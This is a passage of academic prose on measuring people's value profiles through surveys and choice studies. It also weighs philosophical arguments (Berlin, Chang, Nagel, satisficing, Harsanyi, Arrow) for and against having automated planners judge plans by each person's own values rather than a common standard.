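Ratings show how important people say a value is in general, while choice studies show what they would give up for it in a particular case. The best-known choice study is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On the whole, people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

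Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The clusters group national averages, so a person's country is again a poor guide to that person's priorities. The participants were also volunteers who found the website, not representative samples of their countries.

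A forced choice between two outcomes leaves out much of what a value profile should contain. Participants could not say that both outcomes were unacceptable, which a threshold would express. They could not say that the outcomes were equally good, or how strongly they preferred one. The outcomes were also certain, whereas a real car has to choose between risks. Somebody who would save two people over one might still refuse a manoeuvre with only a small chance of saving the two.

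### Asking the same question again

In most choice studies, participants answer each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some questions to see whether people gave the same answers. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. There were ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

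The first study described patients by decades of life gained, child dependants, drinking and criminal record. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. After dropouts, 19 of 30 participants remained for analysis in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

Stability is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it ranges from 50 to 100 per cent. In three pairs in each study, nearly everybody favoured the same patient, and average stability was at least 99 per cent. For the controversial pairs, average stability ranged from 89.7 to 95.3 per cent in the first study. In the second study, the three controversial pairs had averages of 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

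These percentages make people look more consistent than they are when a planner compares two answers. If a person picks patient A with probability 0.86 each time, the chance that two answers differ is

$$2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.24$$

A planner that asks such a person the same question on two days will therefore get conflicting answers about a quarter of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched between "should" and "should not" on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

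People mostly change their minds about close calls, and carelessness does not seem to be the explanation. In all three controversial pairs of the second study, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on average. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar weighted totals (a correlation of 0.43).

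Choices between closely matched options are the most informative for estimating a person's weights, but they are also less reliable. Suppose a traveller gives comfort a weight of 0.58 and thrift 0.42, and can choose a taxi (scoring 9 for comfort and 1 for thrift), a walk (1 and 9) or a tram (5 and 7). The traveller will reliably choose the taxi over the walk, but this shows only that the weight for comfort is above 0.5. Choosing the tram over the taxi shows that it is also below 0.6, but the tram's weighted score is only slightly higher, at 5.84 to 5.64. If the traveller chooses the taxi on another day, the planner will wrongly conclude that the weight is above 0.6.

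*Active learning* makes the problem worse because it picks each new question for the information its answer is likely to provide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's success depends on how much a person's answers vary and whether the assumptions about their preferences are correct.

A single unusual answer can distort a threshold even more. Suppose a traveller normally requires a comfort score of at least 4, and the planner records the lowest score they have ever accepted as their threshold. If they accept a 3 once, the threshold falls to 3, and no later answer can raise it. If the planner instead records the highest score they have ever rejected, one bad-tempered rejection of the bus, which scores 4, permanently excludes it. Boerstler and colleagues did not test thresholds, but a planner that uses them should estimate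 the score at which a person accepts about half the time instead of relying on extreme answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. They compared the predictions of models of the same person, and of different people, for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they simulated decision-makers with a fixed priority order, such as waiting time first, then dependants, then years of life gained. The table shows how often two models agreed when both were random forests, a flexible kind of model.

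| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| One person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| One simulated decision-maker, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People appear to agree with themselves only about 6 points more often than they agree with others, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. This comparison probably understates the gap, which matters because individual profiles would hardly be worth collecting if the gap were that small. The models of different people used all the sessions, with up to 600 answers each, whereas the models of single sessions had at most 60. With so few answers, even models of a simulated decision-maker that never changed its rule disagreed on more than 11 per cent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore come from too little data. If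 the models of different people were also based on single sessions, they would probably agree less often than the table shows, which would widen the gap.

The participants were mostly in the United States and had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent, or might struggle more with the same questions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some changed answers may reflect indifference rather than a change in priorities. Indifference is harmless when a planner is choosing someone's lunch, but it matters more when allocating kidneys, because the patients care which of them is chosen.

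Repeating a question helps when a person has a definite leaning. If each answer is independent and matches the leaning 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers matches it about 95 per cent of the time. If the person is evenly divided, more repetitions will only confirm that they have no preference.

### Questionnaires, pairwise choices and behaviour

A questionnaire can cover many values quickly, and its results are somewhat related to what people do. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from around twenty countries that link value ratings to voting, consumer purchases, occupational choice and other behaviour. They also report evidence from Finland and Israel that people do not inflate their ratings to make a good impression. But ratings do not show how much of one value a person would trade for another. For example, if someone rates thrift 6 and comfort 4, we cannot tell from those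 ratings how much comfort they would give up to save ten pounds.

Existing surveys may also leave gaps. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) used a Dutch panel's answers to an older questionnaire to measure Schwartz's ten values. They could build reliable measures for eight of them, but not for power and tradition. Four of the eight measures rest on only one or two questions each.

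Pairwise choices show how much of one feature a person would trade for another, but only for the features in the question. A planner for everyday tasks could not infer how a person would trade comfort against thrift from how they weigh the features of kidney patients, so it would need new questions for each area of life.

Inferring values from behaviour avoids having to question people, but many weightings can explain the same choice, as in the simulations. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that people also compromise temporarily without changing their priorities. In one of their examples, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asked them to. A program that learned only from that negotiation would give honesty too little weight.

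People can also ground the same value differently, which adds to the difficulty. In another of their examples, one person may defend a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while others oppose it because the pollution is bad for the community.

The methods work best together. A questionnaire can identify the values that matter to a person, a few pairwise choices can establish how much of one value the person would give up for another, and later behaviour can show when the planner should ask again.

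### Trust in a decision-maker with similar values

Matching a planner's values to its user's would be more useful if it also made the user trust the planner more. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman tested whether it does in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021). Each of their 89 participants worked with five software agents whose values resembled the participant's own to different degrees. The agents suggested what to do on entering a building to save a hostage. Participants gave higher trust scores to the agents whose values they rated as more similar to theirs. The same people gave both ratings, so a participant who liked an agent's suggestions may have rated it higher on both trust and similarity. The situation was also imagined, and it is easier to say you trust an agent in an imagined situation than to give it control over a real decision.

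In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, studies software for decisions on which experts may disagree, such as battlefield triage. A central question is whether people would delegate these decisions to the software. Results from the programme's human participants, positive or null, are hard to find. The triage tests described earlier cannot replace them, because people with a given attribute were not asked whether they would let the model decide.

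Future experiments should include an agent that only sounds as if it shares the user's values, as some of Sarah's shopping agents did. If users trusted such an agent as much as one that followed their profile, higher trust would be a reason for concern.

### How precise a profile can be

The reliability of the questionnaires limits how finely they can rank one person's values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of measurement methods, reports a study in 17 countries that grouped Schwartz's values into broad dimensions. Its scale for openness to change had an internal consistency of 0.77 and its scale for conservation 0.75, where 1 would mean that the questions in a scale agree perfectly. If these figures are taken as the reliability of each score, the measurement error has a standard deviation of

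$$\sqrt{1-0.77} \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{1-0.75} = 0.5$$

in units of the standard deviation between people. The error in the difference between the two scores is then about 0.69. Someone who scores half a standard deviation higher on openness than on conservation could easily have the opposite priorities. Scores for single values usually rest on fewer questions, so they are likely to be less reliable still.

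The choice of questions affects how values rank, even when answers are averaged over many people. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split their questionnaire items into two halves twenty times and ranked the values using each half. In three quarters of the splits, six of the ten values stayed within one rank of their usual position and the other four within two. A questionnaire can therefore separate a person's most important values from the least important, but its ordering of the values in between is mostly unreliable.

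This kind of data can't provide exact weights. A planner can reasonably store a rough ranking that allows ties, along with a range for each weight it needs. Group membership is a sensible basis for a first guess about a new user, as long as the planner replaces that guess once the user has answered some questions.

A range is often precise enough. For the original three ways across town, the planner only has to determine whether the traveller's weight for comfort is above 0.5, so a range of 0.6 to 0.8 is enough to book the taxi. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the planner should get an answer from the traveller, although that answer may well be different the next day.

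## Arguments for and against judging plans by each agent's own values

Wyner and colleagues defend individual profiles by arguing that a single universal value hierarchy evaluates all decisions in the same way, although agents differ in their needs, points of view and priorities. Surveys largely support the claim that people's priorities differ. But these differences don't by themselves show that a planner should use individual profiles, because a common rule can be a reasonable response to them. Most countries, for example, set speed limits even though people differ in how fast they like to drive.

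To get from the fact to a rule for planners, an argument needs two more premises:

1. Agents have different priorities.
2. For plans of a certain kind, an agent's own priorities are the right standard.
3. The planner knows those priorities well enough to do better than it would with a common standard.

The third premise depends on measurement, but the second is a moral claim that Wyner and colleagues do not argue for. They say their form of consequentialism is the one that fits their formalism most closely, and they do not advocate it as the only or the best one.

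Of the differences in the first premise, only different priorities are a reason to give each agent its own value profile. A planner that put health first for everybody would still serve different meals to a diabetic and to somebody with a nut allergy, because the same meal affects their health differently. Different needs are therefore a reason to score plans separately for each agent, and different points of view may be too.

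### Plural values and hard choices

Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, argued that people have many ultimate ends, that some of these ends conflict, and that no single scale shows which is highest. He compared assuming such a scale to making moral decisions with a slide rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* explains that he denied both that values can be measured in a common unit and that any value always takes priority over another. He would therefore have rejected both a universal weighting and a universal ranking of values.

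The same reasoning counts against personal weightings and rankings. A traveller who gives comfort a weight of 0.6 on every occasion is also applying a fixed formula, and an app that stores a separate fixed profile for each of a million users applies a fixed formula to each of them. Berlin thought that when values conflict, "the concrete situation is almost everything". His pluralism gives more direct support to letting people choose than to planning from a stored profile. A designer can partly allow for this by letting weights depend on the context and treating the profile as a default that the user can override.

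The argument from pluralism also needs a separate premise about who is entitled to choose, because even if several choices are reasonable, a committee could be the one to choose among them. Berlin's answer was that people value the freedom to choose precisely because their ends conflict. But liberty is only one of the values a pluralist recognises, and Berlin accepted that others sometimes outweigh it, for example when a state compels children to go to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Gray argues that pluralism undermines liberalism's claim to universal authority, while George Crowder and William Galston try to reconcile pluralism with liberalism. Berlin mostly saw an affinity between them, not a logical connection.

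Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are *incommensurable* if no unit measures the value of both. They are *incomparable* if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, a donation to Oxfam may be morally better than a new car even if no unit measures the value of both. Incommensurability is therefore a problem for weighted sums, but one ranking of plans could still be correct for everybody. An argument for judging plans by each agent's own values needs cases in which the reasons that apply to everybody do not settle the choice.

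Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that in many cases neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Suppose a traveller thinks a taxi is neither better nor worse than walking. If the two were equally good, a slightly cheaper taxi would be better than walking. But the traveller may consider the cheaper taxi better than the original taxi and still no better than walking, in which case the original taxi and walking were not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*. They are comparable, but they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

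A single pair of weights cannot represent parity. With equal weights, the taxi, at (9, 1) for comfort and thrift, and the walk, at (1, 9), both score 5, but a slightly cheaper taxi, at (9, 1.2), scores 5.1 and beats the walk. Suppose instead that the weight for comfort can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to thrift, and that one plan counts as better than another only if its total is higher throughout the range. The cheaper taxi then beats the original taxi but neither beats nor loses to the walk. When comfort's weight is 0.4, the walk leads by 5.8 to about 4.3, and when it is 0.6, the cheaper taxi leads by about 5.9 to 4.2. Chang would probably not accept this as an explanation of parity, since she doubts that indeterminacy is what makes choices hard, but a planner only needs to reproduce the pattern.

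In Chang's view, people who face options on a par can create a new reason by committing to a feature of one of them. One graduate may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and another to the financial security of law, and neither has made a mistake. If Chang is right, some differences between people's priorities are legitimate rather than errors that a better universal hierarchy would correct.

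This argument applies to choices about careers, places to live and, as Chang allows, hairstyles and toaster ovens. It does not apply when one option is plainly better. It also does not allow people to commit themselves to anything they like. Committing to murder, for example, cannot make it reasonable, because commitments only work within the limits set by other reasons.

Chang's account of commitment is also hard to reconcile with automation. A person can make a commitment at any time and withdraw it a moment later, and a record of past behaviour cannot include commitments the person has not yet made. Chang says that people *drift* when they take an option without committing to anything about it, for instance when they go to law school because it is the path of least resistance. She considers drifting rational, but a planner that settled every hard choice from old data would make it very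 easy.

### Authority over one's own life

Another argument for judging plans by each agent's own values works even if values are not plural. Even if health matters more than pleasure for everybody, a competent adult is still entitled to order cake. The argument assumes that people are entitled to decide certain matters for themselves, that the plan mainly concerns those matters, that the person has authorised the planner to act, and that the profile matches what the person wants now.

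On some questions, a person's own judgment settles the facts. Chang's examples are which dessert tastes better to someone and whether a week of severe pain would be worse for them than a year of moderate headaches. A universal hierarchy would get some people's answers wrong. On other questions, people can be mistaken and still be entitled to decide. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably save their life, even though the doctor knows the odds better.

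The fourth premise is the least secure, because people have authority over their decisions and a profile is only evidence of what they would decide. If a patient rated a long life highest in a questionnaire last year but refuses surgery today, the refusal takes precedence. A planner can reasonably use a stored profile to choose someone's lunch, but for surgery it should set out the options and ask the patient.

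In his essay, Berlin objected to thinkers who replaced what people actually want with what their "true" selves would want, and then justified coercion as a kind of freedom. A planner could do something similar on a small scale if it inferred from somebody's behaviour that they "really" value health and therefore refused to order the cake. The refusal would be acceptable if the person was trying to lose weight and had asked the planner to be strict.

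This argument applies to personal matters such as food, leisure, medical treatment and spending one's own money, but not to allocating kidneys or emptying a shared bin.

### Reasons that depend on who is acting

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, defends the objectivity of values but also asks where it ends. The relevant distinction is between *agent-neutral* reasons, which anybody has, and *agent-relative* reasons, which somebody has because of their own projects, relationships or actions. For example, everybody has some reason to want a stranger's pain to stop, but a mountaineer's goal of reaching a summit gives only the mountaineer a reason to pursue it.

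Amartya Sen's *Rights and Agency* (1982) applies a similar idea to the evaluation of outcomes. Someone who caused a death may have to judge the result worse than a bystander does, even though both are judging the same state of the world. This would help explain why a planner might treat making a mess differently from leaving an existing one.

Having agent-relative reasons does not entitle an agent to put itself first. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that it may be reasonable to endure hunger in order to climb a mountain, but not to let somebody else go hungry for the same purpose. They consider a simple rule that adds up all the reasons that come from one's own needs and the agent-neutral reasons that come from other people's. Suppose the climb is worth 8 to the climber, and anybody's hunger counts as −5 as an agent-neutral reason, with a further −2 for the climber's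 own. Climbing hungry then scores $8 - 5 - 2 = 1$, and climbing while somebody else goes hungry scores $8 - 5 = 3$. The rule favours the wrong plan, so a planner cannot simply add other people's needs to its user's total.

A universal rule can also contain agent-relative reasons. "Parents should look after their own children first" applies to everybody, although two parents who follow it may compete for the last place in a swimming class. A planner can apply the rule without a value profile for either parent, since it only needs to know whose child is whose. The argument from agent-relative reasons therefore shows that agents may evaluate the same outcome differently, but not that they should have different priorities. It supports individual profiles more strongly when the reasons come from projects people have chosen, such as climbing, because those vary from person to person.

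Christine Korsgaard, replying to Nagel, doubts that dividing values into agent-relative and agent-neutral is the best way to explain their force. She argues that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of personal relations. If so, a carer's reason to get up at night for a patient belongs to neither person's profile alone, and a planner that stores a separate profile for each will not fully capture it.

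### Cruelty and deprivation

All three arguments depend on the assumption that an agent's value profile deserves some respect, but a profile can permit cruelty. In STRIPS-VFR, an agent with a very low threshold for other people's safety may use actions that injure them. Wyner and colleagues say that they aim only to define which actions are acceptable given an agent's values, not to build a moral machine. Their model is consistent with this aim, but anyone who uses it for real decisions has to add a safeguard against such profiles.

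The usual reply is to apply shared constraints before individual profiles. Berlin thought that a free society needs frontiers that nobody may cross, and his examples include torture, punishment under retroactive laws and ordering children to denounce their parents. These frontiers are consistent with his pluralist view that no value always has priority, because they forbid kinds of action, and somebody can accept a ban on torture without ranking security above or below liberty in general.

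In a threshold model, common thresholds alone would not be enough. The agent also supplies the scores, so a cruel agent could give an injury a high score for safety and pass any threshold. The common layer needs its own scores $s_0$ as well as its own thresholds $\theta_0$. If $A_a$ is the set of propositions that agent $a$ accepts, the planner may then bring about only those in

$$A_a^{*} = \{\, p \in A_a \mid \text{there is no value } v \text{ with } s_0(v,p) < \theta_0(v) \,\}$$

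An agent can be stricter than the common layer but not more lenient. The constraint does not require an agent to help someone already in danger, because it only restricts what an agent adds to the world.

Deprivation is a harder problem because the profile harms its owner. Someone who has never been able to afford a taxi may have stopped wanting comfort and set a threshold of 1 for it. A planner that follows this profile will have them walk for years, and their behaviour will seem to confirm that they don't mind. Sen and Martha Nussbaum discuss such *adaptive preferences* at length. Berlin similarly writes that slaves may sincerely proclaim their freedom but are still slaves.

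A shared minimum of 3 for comfort would protect this person, but it would also stop keen walkers from walking. A better constraint would require the planner to offer everyone at least one affordable plan that reaches the minimum, which they could then turn down. This respects people's authority to choose and gives them a chance to discover other preferences, but someone has to pay for the bus.

### Good enough, but needlessly worse

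Wyner and colleagues describe their approach as satisficing, since an agent may choose any plan whose results are good enough. Michael Slote proposed a satisficing form of consequentialism in 1984 because the ordinary form seems too demanding. If people must always bring about the best consequences, it is wrong to spend money on an evening at the cinema when that money could do more good elsewhere.

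In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and argues that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, retells a case by Tim Mulgan in which a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in front of it. If 90 per cent of the best possible result is good enough, shooting Bob is permissible.

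STRIPS-VFR does better than this because it computes no overall total, so "Bob is dead" can fail the threshold for life whatever else the action achieves. A milder form of the objection still applies when a plan passes but a better one is available. With thresholds of (1, 1), the taxi, the bus, the walk and the slow coach all pass, so the planner may book the coach, at (3, 4), even though the bus is better.

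Keeping only Pareto-optimal plans would eliminate the coach but not a minibus that scores (4.1, 1.1). The minibus is Pareto-optimal because it is slightly more comfortable than the bus and slightly cheaper than the taxi, and it passes thresholds of (1, 1). Yet a traveller would prefer it to the bus only if they cared 29 times as much about comfort as about thrift, and such a traveller would take the taxi. The planner therefore needs some information about trade-offs as well as thresholds, even if only a rough range of weights.

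The repair also relies on equal scores meaning equal value. Chang shows that a plan can be "not worse" in any respect and better in one without being better overall, if the two plans are on a par in the other respects. The coach and the bus both score 4 for thrift, and it is safe enough to treat them as equally thrifty when the fares are the same. It would be less safe to treat two holidays as equally beautiful because both score 4 for beauty.

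Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to defend satisficing by measuring effort instead of outcomes. As Slater explains it, people must do at least as much good as a reasonable level of effort would achieve. If they put in more effort than that, they must do as much good as they can with it. Shooting Bob is then wrong if pushing the sandbag is no harder. Slater replies that the view still permits too much. If no effort is required, somebody may spend five units of effort to produce ten units of good, even if slightly more effort would have produced ten thousand. So if shooting Bob is a little easier than pushing the sandbag, it may be permissible. Slater considers amendments that raise the required effort, but argues that they either give similar verdicts or make the theory too demanding again.

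That second problem matters much less for software. Satisficing was supposed to leave people room to live their own lives, and a planner has no personal life to protect. Its effort is computing time, and it may need a lot of it because finding out whether a better plan exists can be very hard. It is therefore reasonable for a planner to book the coach if finding the better option, a bus, would take another hour, but not if it has already found both. A designer can also require a longer search when more is at stake, as with surgery compared with dinner.

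Slater notes that Chappell's rule would make it morally wrong to knowingly buy a lemonade from a machine when a cola at the same price would make you happier, which seems odd. Likewise, a traveller may take the coach just because they fancy it, but a planner that books it for them without being asked can't justify the choice that way.

### A carer and a patient

So far each plan has mainly affected one person. Suppose a patient needs help at night and lives with a relative who provides it. Each of them scores three arrangements from 0 to 10 using their own value profile.

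| Arrangement | Patient | Carer | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carer gets up every night | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| The carer and a nurse take turns | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The patient moves to a care home | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

Suppose first that both people must accept the arrangement. If each has a threshold of 5, only taking turns qualifies. Wyner and colleagues suggest a similar but stricter condition for cooperation, which also covers intermediate states. It would exclude a plan that ended with taking turns but began with an unacceptable trial week in the care home.

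Under a mutual veto, neither person has to live with a result they reject, and nobody has to compare the patient's scores with the carer's. But a veto rewards people for being demanding. If the patient's threshold rises to 7, no arrangement passes. If the carer is so used to losing sleep that 3 seems acceptable, the only arrangement left is the one in which the carer gets up every night. A veto also favours whoever does better without an agreement. When no arrangement passes, the patient still needs help that night, so the carer will probably get up anyway.

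Adding the scores also favours the carer getting up every night, by 13 to 12. A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports adding. If the two people and the household as a whole all rank risky options by expected utility, and the household is indifferent whenever both people are, then the household's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not supply the weights or a common scale. If the carer's scores are doubled, the totals become 16, 18 and 20, and the care home scores highest. If both people's scores are rescaled so that their worst arrangement gets 0 and their best gets 1, all three arrangements tie with a total of 1. The theorem also does not apply to somebody with a strict priority order, because expected utility cannot represent one.

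A planner that protects the worse-off person chooses the arrangement whose lowest score is highest, which is taking turns. This too requires comparing people's scores, since a 6 for the patient has to mean roughly the same as a 6 for the carer. The choice also depends on what "worse off" means. The scores measure how well each arrangement suits each person, but somebody could argue that the patient, being ill, is worse off under all three, and that the planner should therefore give the patient's wishes more weight.

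A planner that knows only how each person ranks the arrangements can't tell how good a compromise is. The patient and the carer have exactly opposite rankings, and these would be the same whether taking turns scored 8 for both of them or 4 for both, although it would be an excellent compromise in the first case and a poor one in the second. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that relying on rankings alone is a general difficulty. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking and meet three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only how people rank those two, and it never lets one person dictate every result. This family can still reach a decision, but a designer who wants one rule for all families can't meet all three conditions with rankings alone.

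### One profile for a group

A planner can also combine the profiles first and then plan for the group as if it were one agent. Tzeng and Dignum cite a method of this kind by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, which can follow different ethical principles, from maximum utility to maximum fairness. In a simplified version with a single weight, the group's weight $w$ is the one that minimises

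$$\sum_i |w - w_i|^p$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight and $p$ is a number the designer chooses. With $p = 1$, the total disagreement is as small as possible. As $p$ grows, the largest individual disagreement matters more and more.

Suppose three people have to travel together and their weights for comfort are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. With $p = 1$, the group's weight is the median, 0.3, and they walk. With $p = 2$, it is the mean, about 0.47, and they still walk. With a very large $p$, it approaches the midpoint between the extremes, 0.55, and they take the taxi. The individual weights are the same each time, so the choice of $p$ determines whether they walk or take the taxi. Tzeng and Dignum rightly insist that aggregation is a normative problem as well as an optimisation problem.

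Combining the profiles first also hides one of the options. Using each person's own weights, the three plans have these totals:

| Weight for comfort | Taxi | Bus | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 4 | 1.8 |

If the planner wants to protect whoever does worst, it should choose the bus, where the lowest total is 4, compared with 2.6 for the taxi and 1.8 for the walk. But no group weight can ever select the bus. A designer who cares about fairness should therefore judge the plans by each profile and combine the results, instead of combining the profiles and then judging the plans. (This assumes, again, that the totals are comparable between people.)

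### The case for a common standard

Strangers affected by a plan have an interest in knowing it in advance, which is a reason to standardise the parts they have to rely on. A pedestrian at a crossing needs to know whether the approaching car will stop, and cannot look up the passenger's value profile. If all cars follow the same rules towards other people, the pedestrian can predict what the car will do, and the passenger can still choose the route and the temperature.

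Equal treatment is a reason to ask whose profile a planner uses. In the triage tests with language models, the attributes belonged to the decision-maker. One ambulance crew with a high score for continuing care would keep the robber on board, while another crew would unload him to make room for the shop clerk. A patient's chance of reaching hospital should not depend on which crew arrives, and a shared triage protocol prevents this. The patient's own profile can still matter later, when the hospital discusses treatment.

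Judging everyone by their own profile is arguably also a form of equal treatment, but it can distribute public money very unevenly. A free transport scheme that followed profiles would pay for taxis for people who love comfort and spend nothing on those who would rather walk. Giving everyone the same travel budget to spend according to their own priorities would avoid this, so the objection is more about how resources are distributed than about the use of profiles.

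The third consideration is accountability. If a delivery robot injures a passer-by, the fact that its owner cares more about speed than safety explains the injury but does not justify it to the person who was hurt. An investigator can compare the robot's behaviour with a published standard, but with a private profile, the investigator can only check whether the robot followed its owner's wishes, and even that requires access to personal information.

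Berlin supplies the main argument for judging plans by each agent's own values. Any single standard that is inflexible enough will eventually fail to fit some new development, and people will then have to conform to it anyway. Tzeng and Dignum give growing concern about the environment as an example of such a development. They also warn against moving a system from one society to another. Agents designed for an individualistic culture may consistently choose what benefits themselves, which people in a more collectivist culture may find unacceptable. A legislature can revise a common standard, but usually more slowly than a user can change an agent's settings.

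Proposals for personalised AI systems mostly combine the two approaches. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues see benefits in adapting language models to their users, since otherwise a few developers decide which values the models follow. They also list dangers, including profiling, loss of privacy, reinforcement of users' biases and exploitation of vulnerable people. They conclude that personalisation needs limits, but leave open what these should be and who should set them.

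*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate these norms. Human professions already work roughly like this. An accountant invests each client's money according to that client's appetite for risk, but does not falsify the books for any client. The role determines which parts of a client's profile are relevant and which requests the accountant must refuse.

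Any such proposal has to answer the question of who has a stake, which Tzeng and Dignum raised in 2025. They list direct users, the people who deploy the system, those whom its decisions affect, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. They favour negotiation between agents that represent different people, but they give no rule for when negotiation fails, and much can depend on that rule, as in the case of the carer and the patient. They also suggest that some systems, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can do without values. This is debatable, since a vacuum cleaner that maps its owner's home and sends the map to the manufacturer raises a privacy question.

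The shared limits can also be mistaken. If one traveller's profile contains an error, that traveller ends up in the wrong vehicle and will probably notice and complain. A mistaken limit applies to everybody, and if it harms only a minority, the majority may never notice. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to give the people subject to them a way to challenge them.
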